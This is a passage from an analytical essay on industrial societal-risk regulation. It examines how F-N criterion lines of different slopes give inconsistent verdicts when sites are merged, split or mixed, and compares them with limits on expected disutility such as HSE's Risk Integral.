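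The same reasoning works for other attitudes to risk. Suppose disutility is n^b. Going from n − 1 to n deaths then adds about b × n^(b−1) to the disutility of an accident. For a system that follows a line of slope −a, the contribution at each n is this increase times L/n^a, or about bL × n^(b−1−a). The total of these contributions is finite only if a is greater than b. If a equals b, the total keeps growing by about 2.3bL with each tenfold increase in N, and if a is less than b, it grows much faster, as a power of N.

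A risk-neutral regulator who wants a finite limit therefore needs a slope steeper than −1, and a regulator with an exponent of 1.2 needs one steeper than −1.2. Even a slope of −2 would not be enough for someone who accepted Wilson's N², since each tenfold increase in the largest accident would add about 4.6L. The earlier match between slope and exponent held for systems with one type of accident, but when there are many types, a regulator might choose a slope of −2 while believing that every death counts equally.

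The argument has two limitations. First, it supports any slope steeper than −1, not −2 in particular. A slope of −1.2 also gives a finite total, though a larger one for the same L. Second, the total with a slope of −1 grows so slowly with the size of the largest accident that the growth may not matter in practice. Even if one accident could kill all 8 billion people on Earth, the line would permit about 23L expected deaths, roughly three times the figure for a maximum of 1,000 deaths. Beninson and Lindell similarly argued that a straight criterion line for reactors keeps the expected harm finite only if there is a largest possible accident, and that there is one because a reactor site cannot release more iodine than it contains.

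A regulator can also set a maximum accident size directly. Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths limits expected deaths per year to 7.5 times the frequency allowed at one death. The argument for a steeper line is strongest when the size of the worst possible accident is uncertain and the regulator does not want to ban everything above an arbitrary size.

### The cost implied by a slope of −2

Høj objects that a steep slope implies absurd amounts of harm if it also represents the regulator's disutility. He values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs, so 100 separate deaths are valued at 700 million, but one accident with 100 deaths is valued at 70 billion with an exponent of 2. The extra 69.3 billion has to represent some harm besides the deaths. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the extra harm is nearly 7 trillion francs, while the whole world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion.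 Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly instead of using a steep slope to represent them.

The milder exponent of 1.2 gives much more credible figures, about 1.1 billion francs of extra harm from a 100-death accident and about 21 billion from a 1,000-death accident. An industrial disaster could plausibly cause losses on that scale through evacuation, lost production and damage to public trust, though the figure would vary greatly from case to case. Høj's calculation is therefore a strong objection to weighting a large accident by the square of its death toll, but only a weak objection to giving it some extra weight.

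A supporter of slope −2 could reply that the line only sets a maximum frequency, which a plant may be able to meet cheaply by storing less of a dangerous chemical or moving a tank away from houses. The line does not require the regulator to spend 70 billion francs on preventing a 100-death accident. The bounded-total argument strengthens this reply because it gives a reason for choosing the slope without relying on an exponent of 2.

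The reply is less convincing when compliance is expensive. Suppose a plant's only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in a million a year. The plant exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of ten, although its expected deaths are only 0.0001 a year. Bringing it down to the line would prevent 0.00009 deaths a year. At 7 million francs per death, that is worth 630 francs a year, or 63,000 if each death is given a weight of 100, as an exponent of 2 implies. If the only way to comply costs 1 million francs a year, a regulator who insists on it makes the operator spend about 11 billion francs for each death prevented. Because the Dutch line is a reference value, an authority could accept the plant and explain why. If the line were an absolute limit, the authority would have to require the spending or close the plant.

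## The case against judging by any criterion line

Supporters of shallow and steep slopes disagree about how much weight a large accident deserves, but they agree that a regulator should compare a system's F-N curve with a line. Evans and Verlander reject this comparison because its judgements can be unreasonable or inconsistent. Both objections apply to steep lines as well as shallow ones, so they matter as much to someone who wants extra weight for disasters as to someone who counts every death equally.

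### A rule that uses only the worst point

Evans and Høj also use the score v, the largest value of F(n)/C(n), to choose between systems. For each design, the regulator finds the death toll at which the curve is highest relative to the line, then picks the design with the smallest v. This is called a minimax rule because it minimises a maximum.

Minimax rules come from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. The best known is Wald's rule, which compares actions by their worst consequences, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains. Suppose one investment pays £1,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, while another pays £10 every year. An investor following Wald's rule would choose the second, even if nine years in ten are good. This may be sensible if the investor has no idea how common good years are, but otherwise it ignores useful information.

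According to Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists call the first situation uncertainty and the second risk. An analyst who has drawn an F-N curve is closer to the second, having already estimated how often accidents of each size happen. To judge by a criterion line, the analyst uses these frequencies to find the worst ratio and then ignores the rest of the curve. The worst ratio need not occur at the largest accident. In the two-accident system described earlier, it occurs at 10 deaths, although the system can also kill 100 people at once.

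### Systems that pass with more expected deaths than systems that fail

Høj illustrates the first objection with the line C(n) = 0.01/n. He compares systems that have one type of accident and just touch the line with a system whose stepped curve touches it at every whole number of deaths, here up to 1,000. They all score exactly 1, but the stepped system has 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many as each of the others. Høj concludes that he cannot recommend criterion lines for evaluating risk.

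A small change to his example makes the line rank two systems the wrong way round. Suppose a plant has one type of accident, which kills 10 people and happens 0.0012 times a year. The line allows a frequency of 0.001 at 10 deaths, so the plant scores 1.2 and fails. But it has only 0.012 expected deaths a year, less than a sixth as many as the stepped system that passes.

A supporter of steeper lines might reply that expected deaths are the wrong measure because they give no extra weight to large accidents. But extra weight makes the verdict look worse, since the stepped system can kill 1,000 people at once and the plant can kill only 10. The table shows the yearly expected disutility of each when the disutility of an accident is n^b:

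| Exponent b | Stepped system (passes) | Single-accident plant (fails) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0038 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.012 | 6.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.019 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 0.12 | 166 |

The result does not depend on using a power of n. Expected disutility is the sum of F(n) × [d(n) − d(n−1)], so the difference between the two curves at each n is weighted by the disutility that the nth death adds. The plant's curve is higher than the stepped curve only at 9 and 10 deaths, by 0.00009 and 0.0002. At 11 deaths the stepped curve is higher by 0.0009, more than three times those two differences combined. If each further death adds at least as much disutility as the one before, the difference at 11 deaths outweighs the other two. The stepped curve is also higher at every other death toll up to 1,000, which adds to its expected disutility.

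This covers risk neutrality and risk aversion as decision theorists usually define it. It also covers a weaker form of risk aversion, in which only the average disutility per death has to rise as accidents get larger. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then give the stepped system an expected disutility of at least 0.0055 × d(10), compared with 0.0012 × d(10) for the plant. To prefer the stepped system, a regulator would have to care almost exclusively about whether an accident reaches 9 or 10 deaths, and hardly at all about how many more people die.

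No real installation has a curve that follows a line through 1,000 steps, but a few types of accident are enough to cause the problem. Suppose a plant has accidents with 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, at yearly frequencies of 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.00001. Its curve touches the line at all three death tolls, so the plant passes. Its expected deaths, 0.028 a year, are still more than twice those of the plant that fails.

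The score can also favour the wrong safety measure. Suppose the operator of the stepped system can afford one of two measures:

- The first prevents every accident that would kill more than 10 people. Expected deaths fall from 0.075 to 0.020 a year, but the score falls only from 1 to 0.91, because most fatal accidents in this system kill 10 people or fewer.
- The second halves the frequency of accidents of every size. The score falls to 0.5, but there are still 0.037 expected deaths a year.

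The second measure scores much better, although it leaves nearly twice as many expected deaths and a 1,000-death disaster still possible. Regulators adopted societal risk limits largely to control such disasters, so the score is seriously flawed as a way to rank safety measures.

The line can misdirect money even when regulators use it only to pass or fail systems. Bringing the single-accident plant down to the line would prevent 0.002 deaths a year. If the same money could reduce every accident frequency in the stepped system by a tenth, it would prevent 0.0075. The line requires only the first improvement. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, cites Evans and Verlander's analysis as showing that F-N criteria tend to lead to higher fatality risks than cost-benefit optimisation without them.

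### Two sites judged separately and together

Evans and Verlander considered the second objection more serious. Suppose a regulator judges two systems separately and then as one combined system. They require three things:

- If both systems are tolerable separately, the combined system is tolerable.
- If both are intolerable separately, the combined system is intolerable.
- If both are just tolerable, the combined system is just tolerable.

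The combined system needs a larger allowance than either part, so its limit is the sum of the two separate limits. A limit on expected disutility then meets all three requirements. If each site has a limit of 1 and an expected disutility of exactly 1, the combined site has a limit of 2 and an expected disutility of 2, so the verdict does not depend on how the sites are divided.

Evans and Høj give an example in which a criterion line breaks these requirements. The line for each site is C(n) = 1/n. Site 1 has accidents that kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.1 a year. Site 2 has accidents that kill 100 people, at 0.01 a year. Each has a score of exactly 1, so each is just tolerable. (These frequencies are unrealistically high, but dividing them and the line by 1,000 would leave the scores unchanged.) The combined limit is 2/n:

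| Deaths n | F(n), site 1 | F(n), site 2 | F(n), combined | Combined limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The combined system scores 0.55, although both sites were at their limits. The score has fallen because the sites reach their limits at different death tolls. At 10 deaths, site 1 uses its whole allowance and site 2 uses a tenth of its own. At 100 deaths, site 2 uses its whole allowance and site 1 uses none.

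Evans and Høj consider only sites that are just tolerable, but by the same arithmetic, two sites that each fail can pass when assessed together. If both frequencies rise by half, to 0.15 and 0.015 a year, each site has a score of 1.5 and fails. The combined frequency at 10 deaths is 0.165, against a limit of 0.2, so the combined system has a score of 0.825 and passes. Combining the sites makes no accident rarer or less deadly, and the expected deaths still total 3 a year, 1.5 from each site. A company that owned both sites could get them approved by having the regulator assess them as one.

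When the limits are added, the error can only go in this direction. If both sites have the same line, the combined ratio at any death toll is the average of the two separate ratios. Its highest value therefore cannot exceed the average of the two sites' highest ratios, so two sites that pass separately always pass together. A criterion line meets the first of Evans and Verlander's requirements but not the other two.

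This happens because a criterion line is many limits, one for each death toll. Each limit is consistent on its own. For example, if a regulator only required that accidents with 50 or more deaths happen at most once in 5,000 years, merging two sites and doubling the limit could not turn two failures into a pass. Such a rule would be the same as limiting expected disutility, with a disutility of 1 for any accident with at least 50 deaths and 0 for any smaller one. But it would be unreasonable, since it would ignore accidents that kill 49 people and treat 5,000 deaths as no worse than 50. A whole line covers the other death tolls, but then two sites can fail at different death tolls, each far enough below the limit where the other exceeds it that they pass when merged.

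### Splitting a site

Regulators do not always increase the limit when a site gets bigger. If they apply the original line, 1/n, to the two sites together, the combined score is 0.11 × 10 = 1.1. This is above the limit of 1, so two sites that pass separately fail when judged as one. If a single site had both types of accident risk, its owner could pass by splitting it into two legal units without making anything safer.

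Spouge and Skjong describe a similar problem with ships. A large passenger ship inevitably has more potential than a small one for accidents with many deaths, so a single line for both is too strict for the large ship and too lenient for the small one. Owners might then replace large ships with several smaller ones, which could increase the total risk. Spouge and Skjong updated the maritime lines for their project to evaluate ships of different sizes consistently.

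Unscaled lines remain in use elsewhere. Schaerlaekens, who works for the Flemish government, reports that Flanders has applied its criterion for major chemical sites to filling stations and wind turbines. A filling station that sells hydrogen is allowed as much societal risk as a whole chemical plant, and a company with 20 such stations is allowed that much for each one. He thinks this defines the problem wrongly, and says that larger activities inherently carry more societal risk, but that this risk is not necessarily less acceptable.

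Some criteria for roads do adjust for size. Spouge and Skjong list a Dutch line for transporting dangerous goods that rises in proportion to the road's length. In Austria, the line below which the risk from a road tunnel counts as negligible rises with the square root of the tunnel's length. A 4-kilometre tunnel therefore has twice the allowance of a 1-kilometre tunnel, while four separate 1-kilometre tunnels have four times the allowance between them. The Danish tunnel criterion in the same list does not depend on length.

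Unscaled limits cause the same problem for expected deaths as for criterion lines. Under a fixed limit of 1 expected death a year per site, the two sites would pass separately and fail together, since they have 2 expected deaths a year in total. However, doubling the limit solves the problem for expected deaths but not for a criterion line.

No single multiplier works for every pair of sites. Two identical sites, each with accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 0.1 a year, have a combined frequency of 0.2 a year at 10 deaths, so the line must be doubled for the combined system to be just tolerable. For the mixed pair, with 10 and 100 deaths, it must be multiplied by only 1.1. A regulator would have to know which death toll was critical at each site before deciding how much to raise the limit, so the standard would depend on the mix of accidents.

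### Choosing between two sites by tossing a coin

The same numbers show a conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice when the probabilities are known. Suppose a country will toss a fair coin to decide which one of the two original sites to build. Site 1 would have accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and site 2 would have accidents that kill 100 at 0.01 a year. Before the toss, the average frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.055 a year, and that of accidents with 100 or more is 0.005. The coin toss therefore has a score of 0.55 on the line 1/n.

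Each site has a score of 1, so the rule favours tossing the coin over choosing either site directly. With the higher frequencies of 0.15 and 0.015, the coin toss has a score of 0.825 and passes, but either outcome gives the country a site with a score of 1.5. A regulator who approved the toss and then checked the chosen site would be certain to reject it.

This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if option A is at least as good as option B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and a third option, C, otherwise must be at least as good as a gamble that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Stefánsson explains this as ignoring what two gambles have in common and judging only the parts that differ. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.

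In the example, let A be site 1, and let both B and C be site 2. Sites 1 and 2 have the same score, so mixing each of them with an even chance of site 2 should produce two mixtures that rank equally. The mixture of sites 1 and 2 is the coin toss, which has a score of 0.55. The mixture of site 2 with itself is just site 2, which has a score of 1. The rule therefore ranks the first mixture above the second, although it ranks A and B equally.

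The conflict remains when one site scores better than the other. If the frequency at site 1 falls to 0.09, its score is 0.9, which is better than site 2's score of 1. But an even chance of the two sites has a score of 0.5, so replacing half the chance of site 1 with a chance of the worse site improves the score.

Whatever function d(n) the regulator chooses, the expected disutility of a coin toss between the two sites is halfway between theirs, so it cannot behave as the score does. No choice of d(n) can therefore make a ranking by expected disutility agree with the score in every case, and the match between slope and exponent cannot extend to systems in general.

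A regulator could not avoid this problem by refusing to judge coin tosses and applying the line only to actual sites, because analysts face similar mixtures whenever they are unsure about a site. Suppose two teams model the same plant. One finds that it has 10-death accidents at a frequency of 0.15 a year, and the other finds that it has 100-death accidents at 0.015 a year. The plant fails under either model. If the regulator thinks each model is equally likely to be right and averages their frequencies, the plant passes with a score of 0.825. Research that settled which model was right would make the plant fail, so the owner would benefit from leaving the question open.

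To avoid this, the regulator could judge the plant under each model separately, without averaging the models. That gives up a different axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, which requires two gambles to be treated alike if they give every outcome the same overall probability. Separate judgement would also be hard to apply consistently, since a single F-N curve already averages over many things the analyst does not know, such as which way the wind will blow when a tank leaks.

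### Whether another slope would help

Changing the slope cannot remove the inconsistency. Take any line C(n) = L/n^a and two sites, one with accidents that kill n₁ people and the other with accidents that kill a larger number, n₂. Each just touches the line, so their frequencies are L/n₁^a and L/n₂^a. Together, at n₁ deaths, they have a frequency equal to the sum of these two, and the combined limit is 2L/n₁^a. Dividing one by the other gives the combined score:

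v = (1 + (n₁/n₂)^a) / 2

The ratio at n₂ is only 1/2, because only the second site contributes there. A consistent rule would give a score of 1. The table shows the results for accidents with 10 and 100 deaths, along with the factor by which both sites could exceed their own limits and still pass together:

| Slope | Combined score | Largest excess that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
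| −0.5 | 0.66 | 1.5 times the limit |
| −1 | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
| −1.2 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| −2 | 0.505 | 2.0 times |

The inconsistency gets worse as the line gets steeper. Only a horizontal line avoids it, but a horizontal line merely limits the total number of fatal accidents, regardless of how many people they kill. Curving the line does not help, because for any shape the combined score is ½[1 + C(n₂)/C(n₁)], which is below 1 whenever the line allows the larger accident less often than the smaller one. Criterion lines are meant to allow larger accidents less often, so no line that serves this purpose can avoid the inconsistency.

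A steeper slope does not remove the objection about unreasonable verdicts either, even if the regulator's disutility matches the slope. With the line L/n² and a disutility of n², a system that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has 13.3 times the expected disutility of a system with one type of accident that just touches the line, although both have the same score. At slope −1 the factor was 7.5, so the steeper line treats systems as equally tolerable even when they differ more in harm, as measured by the regulator's own disutility.

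### How much depends on the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but it is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that the theory describes all rational preferences. If people can rationally reject the independence axiom, criterion lines are not irrational merely because they violate it.

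The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In Stefánsson's version, the first choice involves 34 numbered tickets. One option pays £2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays £2,500 on 33 tickets and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain £2,400. The second choice adds 66 tickets that pay nothing under either option, and many people switch to the chance of £2,500. The extra tickets are the same for both options, so independence requires people to ignore them.

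Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, and Stefánsson with Richard Bradley, defend such preferences as rational. A common justification is that a small risk of getting nothing matters more when the alternative is a certain gain. This does not seem to justify the coin toss between two sites, because choosing one site directly would not protect a certain gain. The coin toss improves the score because the two sites have their worst ratios at different death tolls. Fairness might be a reason to toss a coin if the sites threatened different towns, but an F-N curve does not show who is at risk.

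Risk limits may be inconsistent even with weaker theories of rational choice. Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, examined rank-dependent utility, a theory that can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Its independence condition applies only when the possible circumstances rank in the same order, from best to worst, under each gamble. They showed that risk acceptance criteria may violate even this restricted condition, although the inconsistency is greatest with expected utility. This result concerns acceptance criteria in general, so it supports Evans and Verlander's argument but does not replace their counterexample.

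Instead of independence, the examples with two merged sites rely on the more modest idea that grouping two unchanged sites should not turn two failures into a pass. A regulator could reject this idea too, for instance by treating the limit at each death toll as a separate budget that sites may share. But the regulator would then have to explain why a company may offset too many 100-death accidents at one site against unused allowance at another, when the people near the first site are in the same danger as before.

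A counterexample does not show how often such conflicts arise in practice. If two sites have their worst ratios at the same death toll, combining them causes no inconsistency. If the critical accidents are close in size, the effect is small. For example, at slope −1, two just-tolerable sites with critical accidents of 80 and 100 deaths have a combined score of 0.9. Combining two sites with the same line can never reduce the score to less than half the average of their separate scores. Regulators' choices of anchor point differ by far more than this factor of two, though the possible reduction grows with the number of sites, up to a factor of ten for ten sites.

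The counterexamples also don't settle which disutility function to use. Exponents of 1, 1.2 and 2 all give consistent judgements when a regulator adds up expected disutility, so people who disagree about whether large accidents deserve extra weight could all accept Evans and Verlander's proposal to minimise it. A regulator who gave up the line would still have to decide how much worse, if at all, one accident with 100 deaths is than 100 accidents with one death each.

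## Whether a limit line can be defended or replaced

Evans and Verlander want regulators to replace the line with expected disutility. A regulator choosing between designs would pick the one with the lowest expected disutility. The regulator would judge a single system tolerable if its expected disutility is no higher than a ceiling, U, that the regulator has set.

### Why a ceiling gives consistent verdicts

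Expected disutility is the sum of F(n) × [d(n) − d(n−1)] over all n. If a regulator merges two sites, the merged curve is F₁(n) + F₂(n), so the merged site's expected disutility is the sum of the two sites' values, D₁ + D₂. Evans and Høj set its ceiling at U₁ + U₂. The merged site must therefore be within its ceiling if both sites are within theirs, and must exceed it if both exceed theirs. The argument works for any number of sites and any disutility function. It fails for a criterion line because the score v is a maximum, not a sum.

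If one site passes and the other fails, the merged site may pass or fail. Suppose each site has a ceiling of 1, and their expected disutilities are 1.5 and 0.4. The merged site has an expected disutility of 1.9 and a ceiling of 2, so it passes. The owner of a dangerous site could therefore get it approved by buying a safe one, although the dangerous site's neighbours would be in as much danger as before.

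This is an example of a wider complaint by the philosopher Hansson (2000) in *Seven Myths of Risk*. He objects to judging risks by probability-weighted averages because they ignore who imposes a risk, who consents to it and who benefits. He proposes that officials should have to justify exposing each particular person to a risk, instead of justifying the risk as an impersonal total. An F-N curve doesn't record any of these things either, so his objection applies equally to a criterion line. That objection is a good reason to keep a separate limit on individual risk under either rule.

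Adding up also requires each accident to belong to only one of the systems. O'Donnell warns that indices with an exponent above 1 can give inconsistent decisions if developers use "salami slicing" tactics. Suppose a developer wants to house 100 people beside a plant where one explosion would kill them all. With a disutility of n², the explosion counts as 10,000. If the developer applies for ten blocks of 10 people and the authority assesses each alone, each counts as 100, for a total of 1,000. With an exponent of 1, the total would be 100 either way. The authority can avoid the inconsistency by counting each block as the increase in disutility it causes. The tenth block then counts as 100² − 90², or 1,900, and the ten increases add up to 10,000.

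### Britain's Risk Integral

HSE already used an index of this kind, the "Risk Integral". I. L. Hirst, an HSE analyst, responded to the criticism of F-N lines in a 1998 note that recast the index as an expected utility function. *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (Carter, Hirst and colleagues, 2001) defines it as the integral of F(n) multiplied by n.

The exponent follows from this definition. An accident that kills m people contributes its frequency at every n from 1 to m, so its weight in the index is

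1 + 2 + 3 + ... + m = m(m+1)/2

The formula N(N + 1)/2 gives 1 for a single death, 55 for 10 deaths and 5,050 for 100. For large accidents it is nearly half the square of the death toll, so the exponent is about 2, and each death in a 100-death accident counts as about 50 single deaths. An example from Carter and colleagues fits this formula. They divide the index by the area of a proposed development and get about 2,500 for 30 houses on 1.2 hectares with a yearly risk of 1 in a million. If 2.5 people live in each house, the formula gives 75 × 76 / 2 / 1.2, or 2,375.

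HSE later used a milder version for major hazard sites. In its withdrawn guidance for inspectors, HSE converted the line of slope −1 through its 50-death point into a Risk Integral of about 500,000. The 2001 definition would give about 10 million for the same line up to 1,000 deaths. The lower figure fits an exponent of about 1.4, which gives each death in a 100-death accident about six times the weight of a death in a single-death accident. In the same guidance, HSE told inspectors to prefer expected deaths, which means an exponent of 1. HSE therefore reduced and finally removed the extra weight on large accidents, but kept a measure that can be added up across sites.

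### What the ceiling costs

A regulator who adopts a ceiling has to state an exponent and defend it in public. Officials can present a slope of −2 as a technical convention, but they cannot do the same with a published rule that each death in a 100-death accident counts 100 times as much as a death in a single-death accident. They may find it uncomfortable to publish such a rule, but it gives the public a clear claim to dispute.

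The technical cost is that exponents above 1 make the result depend heavily on the largest accidents, whose frequencies analysts know least about. Take the earlier stepped system, which follows the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths. Only 1% of its fatal accidents kill more than 100 people. The table shows how much of the expected disutility they cause, and how far the total would rise if their true frequency were ten times the estimate:

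| Exponent | Share from accidents with more than 100 deaths | Increase in the total after a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 5.0 times |
| 1.2 | 62% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 95% | 9.6 times |

A criterion line does not avoid this loss of accuracy, which O'Donnell also lists as a drawback of weighted indices. The same error would raise the stepped system's score from 1 to 10, slightly more than it raises expected disutility with an exponent of 2. The line is less sensitive only when a system has its worst ratio at a small death toll, because the large accidents then have little effect on the score.

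Expected disutility also does not account for the uncertainty of an estimate. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, studied the disutility functions that writers had used since the mid-1970s to summarise F-N curves. One parameter in these functions supposedly controls risk aversion, but he showed that the functions are averse to disasters but neutral towards risk, and insensitive to uncertainty about accident frequencies.

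For example, suppose analysts know that one plant has a 100-death accident with a frequency of 0.001 a year. For another plant, they think frequencies of 0.0001 and 0.0019 a year are equally likely for the same accident. The average is 0.001 for both, so the plants have the same expected disutility whatever the exponent. A regulator might still prefer the plant with the known frequency. Bedford proposes a family of functions with two parameters, one for aversion to disasters and the other for aversion to risk, so that the measure responds to such uncertainty.

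This extra sensitivity can reduce the consistency that made the ceiling attractive. A simple way to penalise uncertainty, though not necessarily Bedford's, is to square the expected disutility under each possible frequency before averaging. The uncertain plant then scores 1.81 times as much as the other. However, two sites that each have a known expected disutility of 1 would score 1 each but 4 when merged. A regulator who wants verdicts that do not depend on how sites are grouped therefore has a reason to keep the simple average and deal with uncertainty by requiring better evidence.

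### The line as a screen

Supporters of criterion lines can reply that a line is only a screen, which picks out the systems that need closer study before the ALARP judgement is made. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded HSE's criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. If analysts only study these sites more closely as a result, an imperfect criterion does little harm.

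The reply works when the line is too lenient. The stepped system passes with 0.075 expected deaths a year, but it still falls in the ALARP band, so its operator must look for improvements. The reply doesn't work when the line is too strict and plants that fail are refused. The earlier plant with 10-death accidents fails with only 0.012 expected deaths a year, and no later step corrects the mistake. For the line to be a true screen, failure would have to lead to further analysis, as it can under the Dutch criterion, where an authority that gives reasons may accept a plant above the line.

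The regulator would also have to stop using the line after the screening. HSE expected operators to spend more on a given reduction when a risk was close to the upper limit. If inspectors measured closeness by the score v, merging two sites could reduce the score from 1 to 0.55, and so reduce the amount the operator had to spend. HSE avoided this particular problem by having inspectors use expected deaths to guide ALARP judgements.

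A screen is a rule of thumb. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Adler (2007) asks when such rules are justified. He examines de minimis tests, in which an official's choice depends on whether the probability of some outcome is below a low threshold. American thresholds include a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million and the "100-year flood". A criterion line fits his definition, with a different threshold for each death toll.

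Adler concludes that these tests have no basis in ideal moral theory, which sets rules for fully rational officials who want to follow them. If a small risk matters, a rational official would weigh it against the cost of reducing it, even when its probability is just below a threshold. The tests could still help real officials, who have limited time and make mistakes. But Adler finds that no one has worked out how to tell which shortcuts save enough effort to justify their errors. He also doubts that numerical limits are easier to enforce than vaguer standards, because the parties can dispute the risk assessment behind the number.

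Saving effort is a weak defence of a criterion line in particular. Estimating how often accidents of each size happen takes the most work, and once an analyst has drawn the F-N curve, calculating expected disutility takes only one more sum.

Carter and colleagues describe a shortcut that saves much more work, which HSE used for proposed new installations. Analysts estimated only the worst accident and assumed that the rest of the curve had a slope of −1, so they didn't have to draw it. If the worst accident kills N people at frequency f, then F(n) × n equals f × N at every n up to N, and the approximate Risk Integral is f × N², with f in millionths per year. HSE considered the risk no further if this was no more than 10,000 and no incompatible buildings stood nearby. A worst accident that kills 100 people once in a million years is exactly at this limit. The shortcut could misjudge a site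 with an unusual curve.

### What a pass proves

A system that passes a criterion line is better than a system that fills the line, whatever disutility function one uses. The proof is short. Suppose F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n, and that each further death adds something to the disutility of an accident, so that d(n) − d(n−1) is positive. Multiplying both sides by this increase and adding up over all n gives

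sum of F(n)·[d(n) − d(n−1)] ≤ sum of C(n)·[d(n) − d(n−1)]

The left side is the system's expected disutility, and the right side is that of a system whose curve follows the line exactly. If the system's curve is below the line at any death toll, its expected disutility is strictly lower. This result does not depend on the exponent, and the disutility function need not be a power of n.

Decision theorists call this relation stochastic dominance. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, says that one gamble dominates another if, for every level of utility, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. He also reports the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion that respecting stochastic dominance might be the only property that all reasonable decision theories share. People who reject expected utility theory therefore still have reason to accept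 what a pass proves.

Passing may not be very reassuring, because it shows only that a system is no worse than one whose F-N curve lies along the limit line. With a slope of −1 and a maximum of 1,000 deaths, a pass guarantees at most 7.5L expected deaths a year, where L is the frequency allowed at one death. With no maximum, a system on the line would have unlimited expected deaths, so a pass guarantees nothing to a risk-neutral regulator. Setting a maximum or using a steeper slope makes the guarantee more useful.

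Failing the line shows only that a system is worse than the filled line according to at least one disutility function. One such function assigns 1 to every accident at or above the death toll where the system fails, and 0 to every smaller accident. Under this function, with the threshold at 10 deaths, the plant with 10-death accidents is worse than the stepped system, although it is much better under all the exponents considered earlier, from 0.5 to 2. A system is worse than the filled line under every disutility function only if its curve is above the line at every death toll.

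This suggests that a regulator could keep the line without its faults by passing every system below it and judging the others by a ceiling on expected disutility. The ceiling would equal the expected disutility of a system whose F-N curve lies exactly on the line. Every system that passes the line would also pass the ceiling, so using the line as a shortcut would change no verdict, and verdicts would be consistent across sites. If disutility is measured in expected deaths, the ceiling is 0.075 a year, the upper boundary that HSE gave its inspectors, and the plant with 0.012 would pass.

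The arrangement would not work with a lower ceiling. If the regulator set the ceiling at 0.01 expected deaths a year, the stepped system would still pass because it does not exceed the line, while the plant would fail both tests. A regulator who wants a ceiling this strict has to apply it to every system, including those below the line.

### Doing without a disutility function

People can also agree on a line without agreeing on how bad a large accident is, which is useful in politics. A risk-neutral official might support a slope of −2 to limit expected deaths when the worst accident is uncertain, and a colleague might support it because disasters seem worse than their death tolls alone would imply. The dominance proof gives both of them a reason to accept a pass.

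But they have still made a value judgement, because tilting the line changes which plants pass. The disagreement also returns when the regulator compares safety measures. Bedford points out that this requires ranking F-N curves. If one curve is below another at every death toll, it is better by any standard, and no line is needed. If the curves cross, people with different disutility functions may rank them differently. The score v depends only on each curve's worst ratio, so ranking the curves by v may not reflect anyone's values.

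An official can often avoid choosing one exponent by trying several. In the earlier example, the operator of the stepped system could either prevent every accident with more than 10 deaths or halve the frequency of all accidents. Preventing the larger accidents leaves less expected disutility with exponents of 1, 1.2 and 2, but more with an exponent of 0.5. Officials who would weight large accidents at least in proportion to their deaths can therefore agree to prevent them, although halving the frequency of all accidents has the better score v. Where different exponents lead to different choices, the official at least knows which value judgement the decision depends on.

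### Whether another theory of choice supports the line

Criterion lines violate expected utility theory, so a supporter might turn to a rival theory. The best developed is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. In the standard theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak instead multiplies each improvement by a function R of that probability. R rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does, and a cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probability. For example, if R(p) = p², an even chance of 100 units of utility or nothing is worth 25 units rather than 50.

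The theory can be applied to an F-N curve by treating F(n) as the probability of an accident with n or more deaths in a year, which is accurate when accidents are rare. The probability of avoiding such an accident is 1 − F(n). In the sum for expected disutility, Buchak's theory then replaces F(n) with

1 − R(1 − F(n))

With R(p) = p², this is 2F(n) − F(n)². When F(n) is 0.001, it comes to 0.001999, almost exactly twice F(n). If accidents are rare, every term roughly doubles in this way, so systems keep almost the same order. Any smooth R similarly multiplies the terms by about its slope at p = 1. A regulator who adopted Buchak's theory with a smooth R would therefore reach nearly the same verdicts on rare accidents as one who used expected disutility.

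The theory does not support the line's reversals either. Of the earlier sites, one has 10-death accidents at 0.1 a year and the other has 100-death accidents at 0.01 a year. With R(p) = p² and a disutility equal to the death toll, their weighted disutilities are 1.90 and 1.99. A coin toss between the sites has a weighted disutility of 1.97, which is worse than their average of 1.945, because a cautious decision-maker dislikes the added uncertainty. By the criterion line, the coin toss is better than either site, with a score of 0.55 instead of 1.

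Merging the two sites gives a weighted disutility of 3.87, compared with 3.89 when their separate values are added. The theory is therefore not perfectly additive, and two sites that just exceed their limits could pass when merged. But the discrepancy is only 0.5%, while merging reduces the criterion-line score by 45%.

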